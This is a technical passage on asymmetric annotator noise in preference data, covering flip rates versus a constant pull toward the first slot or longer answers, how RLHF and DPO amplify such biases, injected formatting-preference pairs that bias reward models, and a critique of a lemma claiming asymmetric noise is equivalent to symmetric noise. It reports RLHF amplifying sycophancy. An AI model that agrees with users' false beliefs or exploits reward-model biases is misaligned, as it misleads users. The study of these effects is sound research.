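The reward model then learns the shift as a difference in log-odds. In their example, 20% of the labels come from stressed annotators, whose preferences shift by 15 points. This moves the average preference from 50% to 53% and the reward margin by log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. Label flips can produce the same result. If the long-answer annotator supplies 24% of the labels and the other annotators never flip one, the pooled flip rates are 1.2% toward the shorter response and 7.2% toward the longer one, and the longer of two equal responses again gets 53% of the labels.

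Shared working conditions can make annotators' judgments correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Checks for disagreement between annotators wouldn't catch the shift, because the affected annotators agree with each other.

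The argument is about what would happen if such a shift existed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their numbers as illustrative, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little from people who compare responses. Their shift is more flexible than two flip rates because it can take any size for each type of prompt. Flips change a pair's choice probability η by a fixed formula, ε₋ − (ε₊ + ε₋)η. A third way to model bias is a constant pull, which adds the same amount to every reward margin.

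### What the policy does with the margin

The last step, training the policy on the learned reward, has an exact solution in the ideal case:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The odds of producing A instead of B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(û/β). DPO has the same optimum, with the same β, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

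For two equally good responses, the long-answer annotator's margin is log(5/3), so the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the longer response by (5/3) raised to the power 1/β. This factor is about 1.7 at β = 1 and about 165 at β = 0.1. If the reference model was equally likely to produce either response, the policy produces the longer one 62.5% of the time at β = 1, the same share as in the labels, and 99.4% of the time at β = 0.1. Clean labels would have left the two equally likely at any β. Even the small shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example more than triples the odds at β = 0.1.

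The contrast with symmetric noise is sharper when the shorter response is better. At η = 0.4 and β = 0.1, training on clean labels multiplies the odds of the shorter response by 58. Training on the symmetric annotator's labels multiplies them by 14, so the policy still improves, but less than it should. Training on the long-answer annotator's labels instead multiplies the odds of the *longer* response by 11.

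These factors compare two responses at an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates. The effect on a policy's behaviour depends on all the responses it might produce. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They average the log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, over all such pairs. If the reward model can fit the annotators' preferences exactly, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if this average is positive. Mild optimisation then makes the policy agree more often, but under strong optimisation a few responses with extreme rewards can reverse the direction. The size of the change also depends on the starting policy, and is small if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs before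 training.

The measure averages log-odds, so a few overwhelming wins for one side can outweigh many narrow ones for the other. One-sided flips distort this average because they limit how much a win can count, and the limit is lower for one side. In the length example, the strongest possible win for a short response counts for 0.85, while the strongest for a long one counts for 2.94. If every comparison had a certain winner, the average would favour long responses unless the short one was better in more than 78% of the pairs.

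Shapira and colleagues tested how reward affects behaviour on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses from a model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score and less common on the others. They didn't examine the preference labels used to train the reward models, so the experiment can't show how much of the preference for agreement came from annotators' errors.

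Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the margins. In theory, symmetric noise should therefore not harm it, given enough data, but one-sided noise that reverses the order should harm it at any sample size.

The same kind of amplification occurs with response length in practice. *RRM* (2024) found that the chosen response was the longer one in around 60% of a reward model's training pairs, and that policies trained with that reward model produced longer responses than policies trained on data with more balanced lengths. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, reports that training greatly amplifies a slight length skew in preference data. If the two responses in every pair were equally good, a 60% share would mean a margin of 0.41 and, at β = 0.1, a factor of 58. Both figures overstate the bias if some of the longer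 responses chosen were better.

### Experiments with injected noise

The cleanest test would compare two datasets with the same share of corrupted labels, one corrupted at random and the other always in favour of the longer response. Each experiment below covers part of this comparison.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, seem at first to have made the comparison. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators also say how much better one response is, on a seven-level scale with a tie in the middle. They corrupted some of the grades either by a "systematic shift" of one level or by replacing them with random ones. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models:

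| Grades corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, accuracy stayed between 64.7% and 67.3% under shifts but fell from 65.4% to 45.2% when all the grades were random.

This result doesn't show that systematic errors are less harmful than random ones, because the shift moved each affected grade up or down with equal probability. It also could not reverse a winner, since one level down from "slightly better" is a tie, whereas a random grade favours the wrong response three times out of seven. The experiment therefore compares errors about the strength of a preference with errors that often reverse it. Neither kind favours one side, so we can learn little from it about unequal flip rates. A one-sided version would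 move every grade one level towards the longer response, turning ties into wins for the longer response and narrow wins for the shorter response into ties.

Wu's random swaps are much closer to symmetric flips. When Wu swapped 10% of the HH labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and an 86-million-parameter reward model stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% swapped. The average reward margin shrank much sooner, halving at a swap rate of 16.3% in that model and 32.6% in one with 2 billion parameters. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close pairs, so it captures the general pattern but not the differences between models. Im and Li saw similar robustness when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on a dataset with clearly separated preferences than on one with less distinct preferences.

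However, label noise can harm the policy in ways that the reward model's accuracy doesn't show. Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels grew and disappeared at 50%, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses. Symmetric noise preserves the order of the scores only with enough data, which Wu evidently didn't have.

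Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the clearest or the closest pairs. Swapping the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. This result is relevant to unequal flip rates because, when both rates are below one half, they reverse the recorded majority only in fairly close pairs. However, Wu's swaps didn't consistently favour any property, so they show that close pairs are sensitive to label errors but not how a one-sided error affects them.

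Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, did inject a one-sided preference. They removed responses with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in that formatting and the formatted one always won. With A as the formatted response, the added labels have ε₊ = 0 and ε₋ = 1. Zhang and colleagues then measured how often the reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 other pairs of this kind:

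| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred labels were enough to create a strong bias, whereas Wu's random swaps barely affected accuracy at a 10% rate. However, the two studies measured different things, and the added pairs had an unusually strong effect because the reward model could learn only about formatting from them. The long-answer annotator's errors would be spread over pairs that also differ in content, so the reward model would probably learn less about length from each error.

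Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the bias reached the policy. They used four reward models to rank responses from Llama-3-8B-it, then trained Llama-3-8B-it on each set of rankings with DPO at β = 0.1. All four policies used more bold text and lists than the original model. One of the reward models was trained without the added pairs, so those pairs can't account for all of the increase. That reward model already mildly favored bold text, and Llama-3-8B-it used both bold text and lists heavily before DPO.

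## Flip rates compared with a constant pull toward one side

With fixed flip rates, an annotator is as likely to pass over a superb short response as one that is only slightly better than its longer rival. This suits some mistakes better than others. An annotator who likes length may let it settle a close comparison but still reject a long answer that is nonsense. The main alternative to flip rates describes such an annotator by adding a constant pull b to the reward margin before the choice:

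$$q = \sigma(u + b).$$

A positive b favours A. At b = 0.5, the annotator chooses as if A's reward were 0.5 higher, which multiplies the odds of recording A by 1.65 in every comparison. Training on many such labels gives a margin of u + 0.5, which is 0.5 above the true margin u for every pair. Most recorded labels favour the wrong response only when B is better by less than 0.5. With the long-answer annotator's flip rates, that threshold is 0.81.

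### Order effects and how to fit them

Davidson and Beaver introduced this model in 1977 to extend Bradley-Terry to comparisons in which the order of the two items affects the choice. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) gives home advantage in sport and White's advantage in chess as examples. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) distinguishes additive from multiplicative order effects and credits Davidson and Beaver with a parameter for the multiplicative kind. Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm, so their parameter becomes b on the reward scale.

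Several groups now use the model for AI judges. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge its own b for the slot a response appears in. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar formula as a minimum for any evaluation based on comparisons.

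We can estimate b by logistic regression with one extra variable, which is +1 when a given response appears first and −1 when it appears second. The regression estimates b and the reward scores together by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices. The simplest case is a pair that the judge sees many times in both orders. The log-odds of choosing response X are u + b when X comes first and u − b when it comes second, so half their sum is u and half their difference is b. If X wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, which gives u = 0.90 and b = 0.49. *BayesJudge* derives the same result for judges that may also declare a tie, because the chance of a tie cancels out of the odds.

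If each pair is shown in only one order, the data determine the sum u + b but not u and b separately. Cai and colleagues prove that b can still be recovered without swaps if the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose X appears before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The true margins around this loop add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. But if every response from one model comes first and every response from another comes second, b can't be distinguished from a difference in quality between the models.

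A pull towards length is harder to fit, because swapping the order of two responses doesn't change which one is longer. Liu and colleagues score models instead of individual responses, so they can use the fact that the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter. Their length term grows with the logarithm of the length ratio and is zero when the lengths are equal. But if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the fitted pull will include some real difference in quality.

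### Where the two models disagree

The table shows the chance that the annotator records A under each model. The last column uses a pull fitted to match the flip rates on close pairs. This fit also requires multiplying every reward margin by 0.69.

| True margin u | No bias | Flip rates of 5% and 30% | Pull of 0.5 | Pull of 0.51, margins × 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
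| −3 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

When two responses are equally good, the models' predictions are nearly identical. At a margin of −1 they differ by 10 points, mostly because the models scale the margin differently. Nobody observes reward margins directly, so a fit can stretch or shrink them. Liu and colleagues' model includes a scaling factor for each judge, which they call its sensitivity. After rescaling, the two models stay within about 2 points of each other for all margins between −1 and 1.

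Clear wins for B distinguish the flip rates from a constant pull. Twenty labels at a margin of −5 would include about six for A under the flip rates, but one or none under either pull. Clear wins for A help less in this example, because ε₊ is only 5%.

A pull is also a kind of instance-dependent noise. If a pull of 0.5 only ever turns a clean draw of B into a recorded A, it flips 3% of those draws at a margin of −3, 24% at 0 and 38% at 3. In the flip-rate model, the rate is 30% at every margin.

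Tests on equal pairs therefore can't be used to distinguish the two models. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two answers with the same content in 100% of pairs. This result is equally consistent with a very large pull and with flip rates of 0 and 1. It also doesn't show whether the judge would choose an elaborate wrong answer over a short correct one.

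A more elaborate test by Liu and colleagues has a similar limit. They show that leaving response order out of the fitted model makes a judge look less sensitive to quality, even if each pair appears in both orders. When most pairs are close in quality, the fitted sensitivity shrinks by a factor of about 1 − D². Here D is the share of equal-quality pairs on which the judge picks the first response, minus the share on which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity is about 36% of the true value. In held-out data from 15 judges, the observed factor was on average 3% above the predicted one, and the two correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

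That strongly supports including slot in the model, but fixed flip rates imply the same factor for close pairs. If the long-answer annotator's rates applied to slots, the fitted sensitivity would be 0.65 without a slot term and 0.69 with one. The ratio is 0.94, which equals 1 − 0.25². Liu and colleagues also found that adding slot lowered the prediction loss on held-out data by 14% to 23% across four datasets, but they compared this with a model that had no slot term, not with one that used flip rates.

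### Combining limits with a shift

Researchers who study perception use a curve that contains both models. In a typical experiment, an observer reports which of two lights is brighter, and the researchers plot the share of choices for one light against the difference in brightness. A bias towards one light shifts the curve sideways. The curve may also stop short of 0 and 1, because observers sometimes blink or press the wrong key even when the difference is obvious. These errors are known as lapses, and the rates at which they occur are lapse rates. For preference labels, the combined curve is

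$$q = \varepsilon_- + (1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-)\,\sigma(u+b).$$

In the combined model, the probability of recording A approaches ε₋ when B is overwhelmingly better and 1 − ε₊ when A is. Setting the pull b to 0 gives the flip-rate model, and setting both flip rates to 0 gives the model with only a constant pull. With a pull of 0.5 and flip rates of 5% in each direction, the annotator records A 61% of the time at a margin of 0 and 12% of the time at a margin of −3.

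An annotator who ignores quality in 35% of comparisons, and picks the longer response in 86% of those, has the long-answer annotator's flip rates of 5% and 30%. The sum of the two rates is how often the annotator ignores quality, and their ratio shows which side the annotator favors in those cases. factorBT, a 2019 model by Bugakova and colleagues, uses a similar idea. Liu and colleagues describe it as a mixture of choices based on quality and choices based on other features.

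Flip rates suit errors that don't depend on the size of the margin. An inattentive annotator who clicks at random is wrong as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, and if the clicks favour one side, the two rates are unequal. Similarly, an annotator who misreads the instructions and picks the most detailed answer will choose a long response however bad it is. A constant pull suits biases that a large enough difference in quality can outweigh, such as a taste for length or a slight lean toward the first slot that matters only when the annotator is undecided.

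A rater who always gives the same answer is the extreme case for flip rates. *BayesJudge* added to a synthetic dataset a simulated rater who always answers A, then estimated a table of error rates for each rater. This rater's table correctly converged to A in every row, and the estimates for the comparisons themselves barely changed. A constant pull could reproduce this rater only if it were infinite. Real judges can come close to this behavior. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgments when it saw the same pairs in both orders. Even if the two responses in every pair were equally good, that would require a pull of at least 4.6.

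Leaving lapses out of the fit can distort the other estimates. Under a pure pull of 0.5, a label for A at a margin of −5 has a probability of 1%. If the data contain more than a few such labels, the fit will shrink all the margins or raise b to make those labels more probable. But estimating the limits requires clear pairs, and a dataset of close comparisons has few.

*BayesJudge* models human raters with error rates and AI judges with a constant pull toward one side. On human and AI judgments of summaries from SummEval, removing the human error rates lowered the log-likelihood of held-out data by 0.07 per item, and removing the pull lowered it by 0.13. Both parts improve prediction, but the study didn't try a pull for people or error rates for AI judges, so we can't tell from it which model suits which group.

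### Does slot bias fade when one response is clearly better?

The two models predict different effects from swapping the order of the responses. If a judge wrongly rejects a better first response 5% of the time and a better second response 30% of the time, moving a response from the second slot to the first raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, whatever the margin. With a constant pull of 0.5 toward the first slot, the same move raises it by 24 points when the responses are equally good, 20 points at a margin of 1 and 5 points at a margin of 3.

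Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, provide the most extensive evidence. They collected more than 100,000 verdicts from 15 AI judges on two benchmarks and found that judges chose the same response in both orders more often as the quality gap grew. This fits a constant pull toward one side, but part of the link comes from how they measured the gap. They used the judges' own verdicts to calculate the distance between a model's win rate and one half, and counted a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. A judge that often changes its verdict will therefore seem to face small gaps. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on only 23% of pairs from the DevBench benchmark, so its average gap could not exceed 0.115 on a scale that runs to 0.5.

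Consistency would also rise with the gap under fixed flip rates, because chance matters less on clear pairs. If verdicts in the two orders are independent, a judge with flip rates of 5% and 30% gives the same verdict in both orders on 47% of equal pairs and at most 68% of clear ones. Under a constant pull, agreement starts at the same 47% but approaches 100% as the gap grows. The inconsistency that remains on the clearest pairs would therefore help distinguish the two explanations. Shi and colleagues note that exceptions to the overall trend are common, but these may be mostly close pairs, so they don't settle the question. They also measured how much inconsistent verdicts favoured one slot. The GPT judges stayed close to balanced at every gap, while the Claude and Gemini Pro judges became more balanced as the gap grew.

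Support is weaker when quality is measured independently. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) had a language model compare pairs of research papers in both orders, and used the difference between their peer-review scores as the gap. Judgments were more consistent when the gap was larger, but this relationship was weak, though statistically significant. The study deliberately chose papers of clearly different quality, so it included few close pairs, where a pull would have had its full effect.

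On a rating scale, a constant bias can appear smaller when the judge has a strong preference. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts verdicts to numbers from +2, for "A much better", to −2, for "B much better", where A is the response in the first slot. The slot bias is half the sum of the verdicts from the two orders. According to the study, this estimate can be distorted near the ends of the scale. For example, a judge with a preference of 2 and a slot bias of 1 should give verdicts of 3 and −1, but the scale stops at 2, so the estimated bias is 0.5 instead of 1.

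Some early evidence of slot bias came entirely from close pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested judges on two similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, and most judges favoured the first. The flip-rate and constant-pull models both predict a large effect on such pairs.

An experiment that changes the bias directly is more useful. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gave Gemma, an open-weight Google model used as a judge, a prior in favour of the first slot. This raised its position effect by 0.193 on 24 items from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, but by less than 0.01 on 96 items from two other benchmarks. A pull would produce this pattern if the other items were clearer to Gemma. However, the sample is small, the study didn't select items by quality gap, and a second judge, Qwen, behaved differently.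 Its tied votes favoured the first slot, and a prior in favour of the second slot reduced this imbalance on all three benchmarks.

Neither a constant pull nor a constant pair of flip rates seems adequate for length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, compared how often judges and people chose the longer of the same two responses. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer response 0.2 points less often than people when the lengths differed by under 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one response was at least twice as long as the other. A length term that grows with the length ratio, like the one in Liu and colleagues' model, would fit these results better than one that depends only on which response is longer.

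## When two error rates reduce to one

Two error rates reduce to one when errors depend only on slot and annotators see each pair equally often in both orders. Swapping the two responses in a record reverses its label, so an error in one direction becomes an error in the other. This reasoning fails for errors that depend on length or source, although some researchers use it to argue that preference labels never need two error rates. If they were right, the long-answer annotator would do no more harm than one who errs 17.5% of the time in both directions, and developers could use methods designed for symmetric noise.

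Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) state the claim in one sentence, without proof, in their paper on *ROPO*, a method for training policies on noisy labels. They use it to help justify studying only symmetric noise. Nishimori and colleagues cite their work and set out to prove the claim for general flip rates.

### The proof by swapping

Swapping the two responses in a record changes the sign of the reward margin. It also changes the sign of the label, if the label is +1 when the first response is preferred and −1 when the second is. The loss on a record depends only on the label multiplied by the margin, so it stays the same. A developer can therefore swap the responses in any of the records without changing any reward model's loss.

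Next, Nishimori and colleagues imagine tossing a fair coin for every possible ordered pair of responses. If the coin lands heads, they swap the responses and reverse both the true label and the recorded one. Let π be the share of pairs in which A was truly better before the swaps. Among the records whose first response is now truly better, a share π are pairs in which A was better and stayed first. The other 1 − π are pairs in which B was better and moved to first place. The flip rate in this group is therefore

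$$\bar\varepsilon_\pi = \pi\,\varepsilon_+ + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_-,$$

and the same calculation gives the same rate when the second response is better. This result is their Lemma 1: the loss under asymmetric noise is equivalent to the loss under symmetric noise. For the long-answer annotator, the merged rate is 17.5% if the longer response is better in half the pairs, 10% if it is better in 80% and 25% if it is better in 20%.

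They then use the lemma to argue that noise cannot change which of two reward models has the lower loss if the loss is symmetric. A loss is symmetric if its values at a margin and at the negative of that margin always add up to the same constant.

### Where the proof breaks down

A small example contradicts that conclusion. Suppose an annotator never rejects a better long response but rejects a better short one 40% of the time, so ε₊ is 0 and ε₋ is 0.4. Both rates are below one half, as the proof requires. In a set of 1,000 pairs, the longer response is truly better in 400. The annotator records the longer response in all 400 and in 240 of the other 600. By the lemma, this is symmetric noise at a rate of 24%.

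We can compare two very simple reward models, one that always favours the longer response and one that always favours the shorter. Under symmetric noise of 24%, the choices of a model with a true error rate of e would differ from the labels in a fraction 0.24 + 0.52e of comparisons.

| Reward model | True error | Disagreement the lemma predicts | Actual disagreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
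| Always favours the longer response | 60% | 55.2% | 36% |
| Always favours the shorter response | 40% | 44.8% | 64% |

The worse model fits the recorded labels better. The same reversal occurs with smooth losses, such as the sigmoid loss, a symmetric loss that the paper recommends. With a margin of 1 in every pair, the model that favors length has a higher sigmoid loss than the other model on the true labels (0.55 against 0.45) but a lower one on the recorded labels (0.44 against 0.56).

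The mistake is to treat an average flip rate as the rate for every pair. Symmetric noise requires the same flip rate in every pair, but the coin tosses only equalise the average rates of two groups of records. Each group still mixes pairs whose labels are never flipped with pairs whose labels are flipped 40% of the time. All 240 flips remain in pairs where the shorter response is better, and a reward model can detect which response is shorter regardless of the order in the file. In effect, the swaps turn asymmetric noise into instance-dependent noise with a symmetric average.

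Swapping cannot help because it leaves every reward model's loss unchanged, as the proof's first step shows. Training on the swapped records therefore produces the same scores as before, including any bias toward longer responses.

How much this matters depends on how the true label is defined. If every pair has one certain winner, a reward model that ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly disagrees with only 24% of the labels, fewer than either simple model does, so training can still find the right answer when both flip rates are below one half. But Nishimori and colleagues let the true label vary at random, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The same numbers then apply to a single pair with 1,000 labels. Error-free annotators would prefer the longer response 40% of the time, but 64% of the recorded labels favour it, so training learns the wrong order.

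The paper's example of asymmetric noise, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, is an even clearer case. If GPT-4's response is better in 70% of the pairs, the lemma's formula gives a merged flip rate of 30%. But the labels would be the same if GPT-4's response were better in 10% of the pairs, or in all of them. Although the example lies outside the paper's assumptions, it shows that the average error rate can be moderate even when the labels carry no information about which response is better.

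The experiments in the 2025 version don't test the equivalence, because they flip labels at random with a single rate. A later version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its abstract states that asymmetric preference noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise", without any condition on how annotators see the pairs or what their errors depend on.

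### One error rate for evaluation

As noted earlier, *RewardUQ*, a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, treats a pair and its swapped copy as the same piece of data. That point concerns how to score a reward model, not how labels go wrong. A single accuracy figure is enough for scoring because there are no separate positive and negative classes.

That is a sound way to score predictions when the order of the responses is arbitrary, but the single figure is the same kind of average as the one in the lemma. The Gemma reward model that Zhao and colleagues tested has error rates of 19.1% and 52.4%, which pool to about 33% on their test pairs. If the pairs are in random order, the pooled rate applies in both directions, even though the model treats long and short responses very differently.

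The framework also counts each pair in both orders when it measures calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. This prevents an arbitrary order from affecting the result, but it can make a length bias look like general overconfidence on a calibration plot. Suppose a reward model gives the longer of two equally good responses a 62.5% chance of winning. The doubled data then contain predictions of 62.5% and 37.5%, when both should be 50%.

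### Swapping before the annotator chooses

Swapping the responses does work if it happens on the annotator's screen. Suppose the flip rates depend only on slot, so the better response loses with probability ε₊ when it appears first and ε₋ when it appears second. Response X has a true probability η of being preferred to response Y and appears first in a share w of the labellings.

When X is first, the annotator records it as preferred with probability (1 − ε₊)η + ε₋(1 − η). When X is second, the probability is (1 − ε₋)η + ε₊(1 − η). Weighting these by w and 1 − w gives

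$$q_X = (1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-)\,\eta + w\,\varepsilon_- + (1-w)\,\varepsilon_+.$$

With balanced presentation, w is one half. Writing ε̄ for the mean of the two flip rates, the formula becomes

$$q_X = (1-2\bar\varepsilon)\,\eta + \bar\varepsilon.$$

This is identical to symmetric noise at the mean of the two error rates. Liang and colleagues derive the same expression for the preferences that DPO learns from symmetrically flipped labels.

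The lemma is therefore correct if we also assume that every pair is equally likely to appear in either order and that the errors depend only on the order. The better response then comes first half the time, so π is always one half and the lemma's formula reduces to the mean of the two flip rates. The flip rates don't both have to be below one half, as long as their sum is less than 1.

The table shows what happens without balance to an annotator who has flip rates of 5% and 30% for the first and second slots.

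| Share of labellings in which X is first | X's share of labels when X and Y are equally good | True preference for X at which X gets half the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% | 69% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 62% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 80% | 57.5% | 38% |
| 100% | 62.5% | 31% |

An imbalance does the most damage when it correlates with something the reward model can detect. If a developer always shows a new model's response first and an old model's second, the slot bias becomes a bias towards the new model. A response from the new model then gets a learned margin of 0.51 over an equally good one from the old model, and the reward model can assign that margin to any feature that distinguishes their writing. Shuffling the order of the responses in the stored records afterwards does not help, because the annotator has already seen the new model's response first every time.

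Randomizing the order of the two responses before each labelling is enough to prevent this. A response that is compared only once still appears in just one slot, but that slot is random, so the effect averages out over a large dataset. Collecting labels in both orders removes the remaining random variation, but requires twice as many labels per pair.

### What balance costs and what it leaves

Balanced presentation removes the bias towards one slot but doesn't remove the errors. When Llama 3.1 70B judged summaries in the experiment by He and colleagues, its flip rates were about 72% and 6%. With balanced presentation, its labels have symmetric noise at a rate of 39%. By Im and Li's formula, training on them would require about 22 times as many examples as training on clean labels.

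Developers can recover some of this loss by storing the slot. Llama's rare votes for the first summary are much more reliable than its votes for the second, but a training method that uses only the mean rate has to give both the same weight. For pairs of nearly equal quality, a method that uses the slot and both flip rates gets about 1.8 times as much statistical information from each of Llama's labels. For an annotator with flip rates of 5% and 30%, the gain is only about 7%, so the mean rate is nearly as good.

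Another option is to collect labels in both orders and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Suppose every pair has a definite winner and errors in the two orders are independent. With error rates of 5% and 30%, both labels are right in 66.5% of pairs and both are wrong in 1.5%, so 2.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. For Llama, the error rate would fall from 39% to about 15%, but around 70% of the pairs would be lost. The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because an AI judge that mislabels a pair in one order may well mislabel it in the other. The filter also removes more close pairs than clear ones, which changes what the dataset covers.

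### Balance under a constant pull

The errors may not follow fixed flip rates at all. If the annotator instead has a constant pull b towards the first slot, balanced presentation gives

$$q_X = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(u+b)+\sigma(u-b)\right],$$

where u is the true margin of X over Y. This equals one half when u is 0 and rises with u, so the better response always gets more than half the labels, and ranking responses by their recorded majorities gives the true order. The result is not quite symmetric noise, though, because the equivalent flip rate depends on the margin:

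| True margin between the responses | Equivalent flip rate, pull of 0.5 | Equivalent flip rate, pull of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.0% | 29% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

A method that assumes one symmetric rate would therefore correct some pairs too much and others too little. The error in the correction is negligible for a pull of 0.5 but substantial for a pull of 2.

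The same reasoning covers any slot bias in which the annotator becomes more likely to choose the first response as its true margin over the second increases. Let h(u) be the chance that the annotator chooses the first response when that margin is u. If X's true margin over the other response is u, the probability that X is the recorded choice, averaged over both orders, is ½[1 + h(u) − h(−u)], which is above one half whenever X is better. Developers can therefore balance the order without first settling whether flip rates or a pull describe their annotators. They need to know that only if they also want accurate margins.

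### Length and source survive the swap

Changing the order of the responses on the screen doesn't change which one is longer. The long-answer annotator records the longer response with probability 0.30 + 0.65η in either slot, so averaging over the slots doesn't change this probability or the bias. An auditor who sorted the errors only by slot could easily conclude that the noise was symmetric.

When an annotator has both kinds of bias, balancing the order of the responses removes only the bias toward the first slot. Suppose a pull of 0.5 favours the first slot and another pull of 0.5 favours the longer response. Between two equally good responses, the annotator chooses the longer one 73.1% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 61.6%, close to the 62.2% that the length pull would produce alone.

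Slot is easy to balance because an experimenter can assign it at random without changing the response. A developer can also hide or shuffle the names of the models that wrote the responses, if annotators see them. For bold type, the developer could show annotators each response with it half the time and without it half the time, and train the reward model only on the plain text. Length is harder to balance because making a response longer usually changes its content. A model's style is also part of its text, and rewriting both answers in one style removed only part of the self-preference that Chen and colleagues measured.

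Choosing pairs so that the longer response is truly better in half of them is not a substitute for random assignment, because it leaves the annotator's errors in each pair unchanged. The long-answer annotator's 1,000 comparisons already have this property. A reward for length and a reward for brevity would each be right in 500 of them, but the reward for length would agree with far more of the recorded labels.

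## Estimating the two error rates

Balanced presentation cannot even out errors that depend on length, so a developer who wants to correct the labels of the annotator who favors long answers has to estimate both flip rates. What the developer can learn about these rates depends on whether the data include trusted answers for some pairs, judgments of the same pair in both orders, labels from several annotators, or only one label per pair.

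### Pairs with trusted answers

The most direct method uses gold pairs, for which the developer knows the better response. The annotator judges them without knowing they are a test, and the developer counts the errors in each direction. Suppose the annotator gets 10 wrong out of 200 pairs in which the longer response is better, and 60 wrong out of 200 in which the shorter one is. The standard error of a rate ε estimated from n pairs is √(ε(1 − ε)/n), so the estimates are 5% ± 1.5 points and 30% ± 3.2 points. The gap between them is 25 ± 3.6 points. The ratio of the higher rate to the lower is far less certain, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 11, because the lower rate is estimated from only 10 errors.

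It helps to have equal numbers of pairs in each direction. In a random sample of 400 pairs, the longer response might be better in 320, leaving only 80 for estimating ε₋ and raising its standard error to 5.1 points.

A developer who audits existing labels needs to account for how common each label is in the full dataset. Checking 200 "A" labels and 200 "B" labels from the long-answer annotator would reveal about 48 errors among the "A" labels and 13 among the "B" labels. Sorting those 400 pairs by their true winner then gives flip rates of about 8% and 20% instead of the correct 5% and 30%, because the sample contains too many "B" labels. Weighting the two samples by each label's share of the full dataset (62.5% and 37.5%) recovers the correct rates. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) gives the formulas that link flip rates to the share of each recorded label that is wrong.

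Gold answers can be wrong or debatable. The table shows the results that a very large count would give for the long-answer annotator if each response were better in half the pairs.

| Gold answers | Measured ε₊ | Measured ε₋ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, with a certain winner | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| 10% wrong at random | 11.5% | 36.5% | 25 points |
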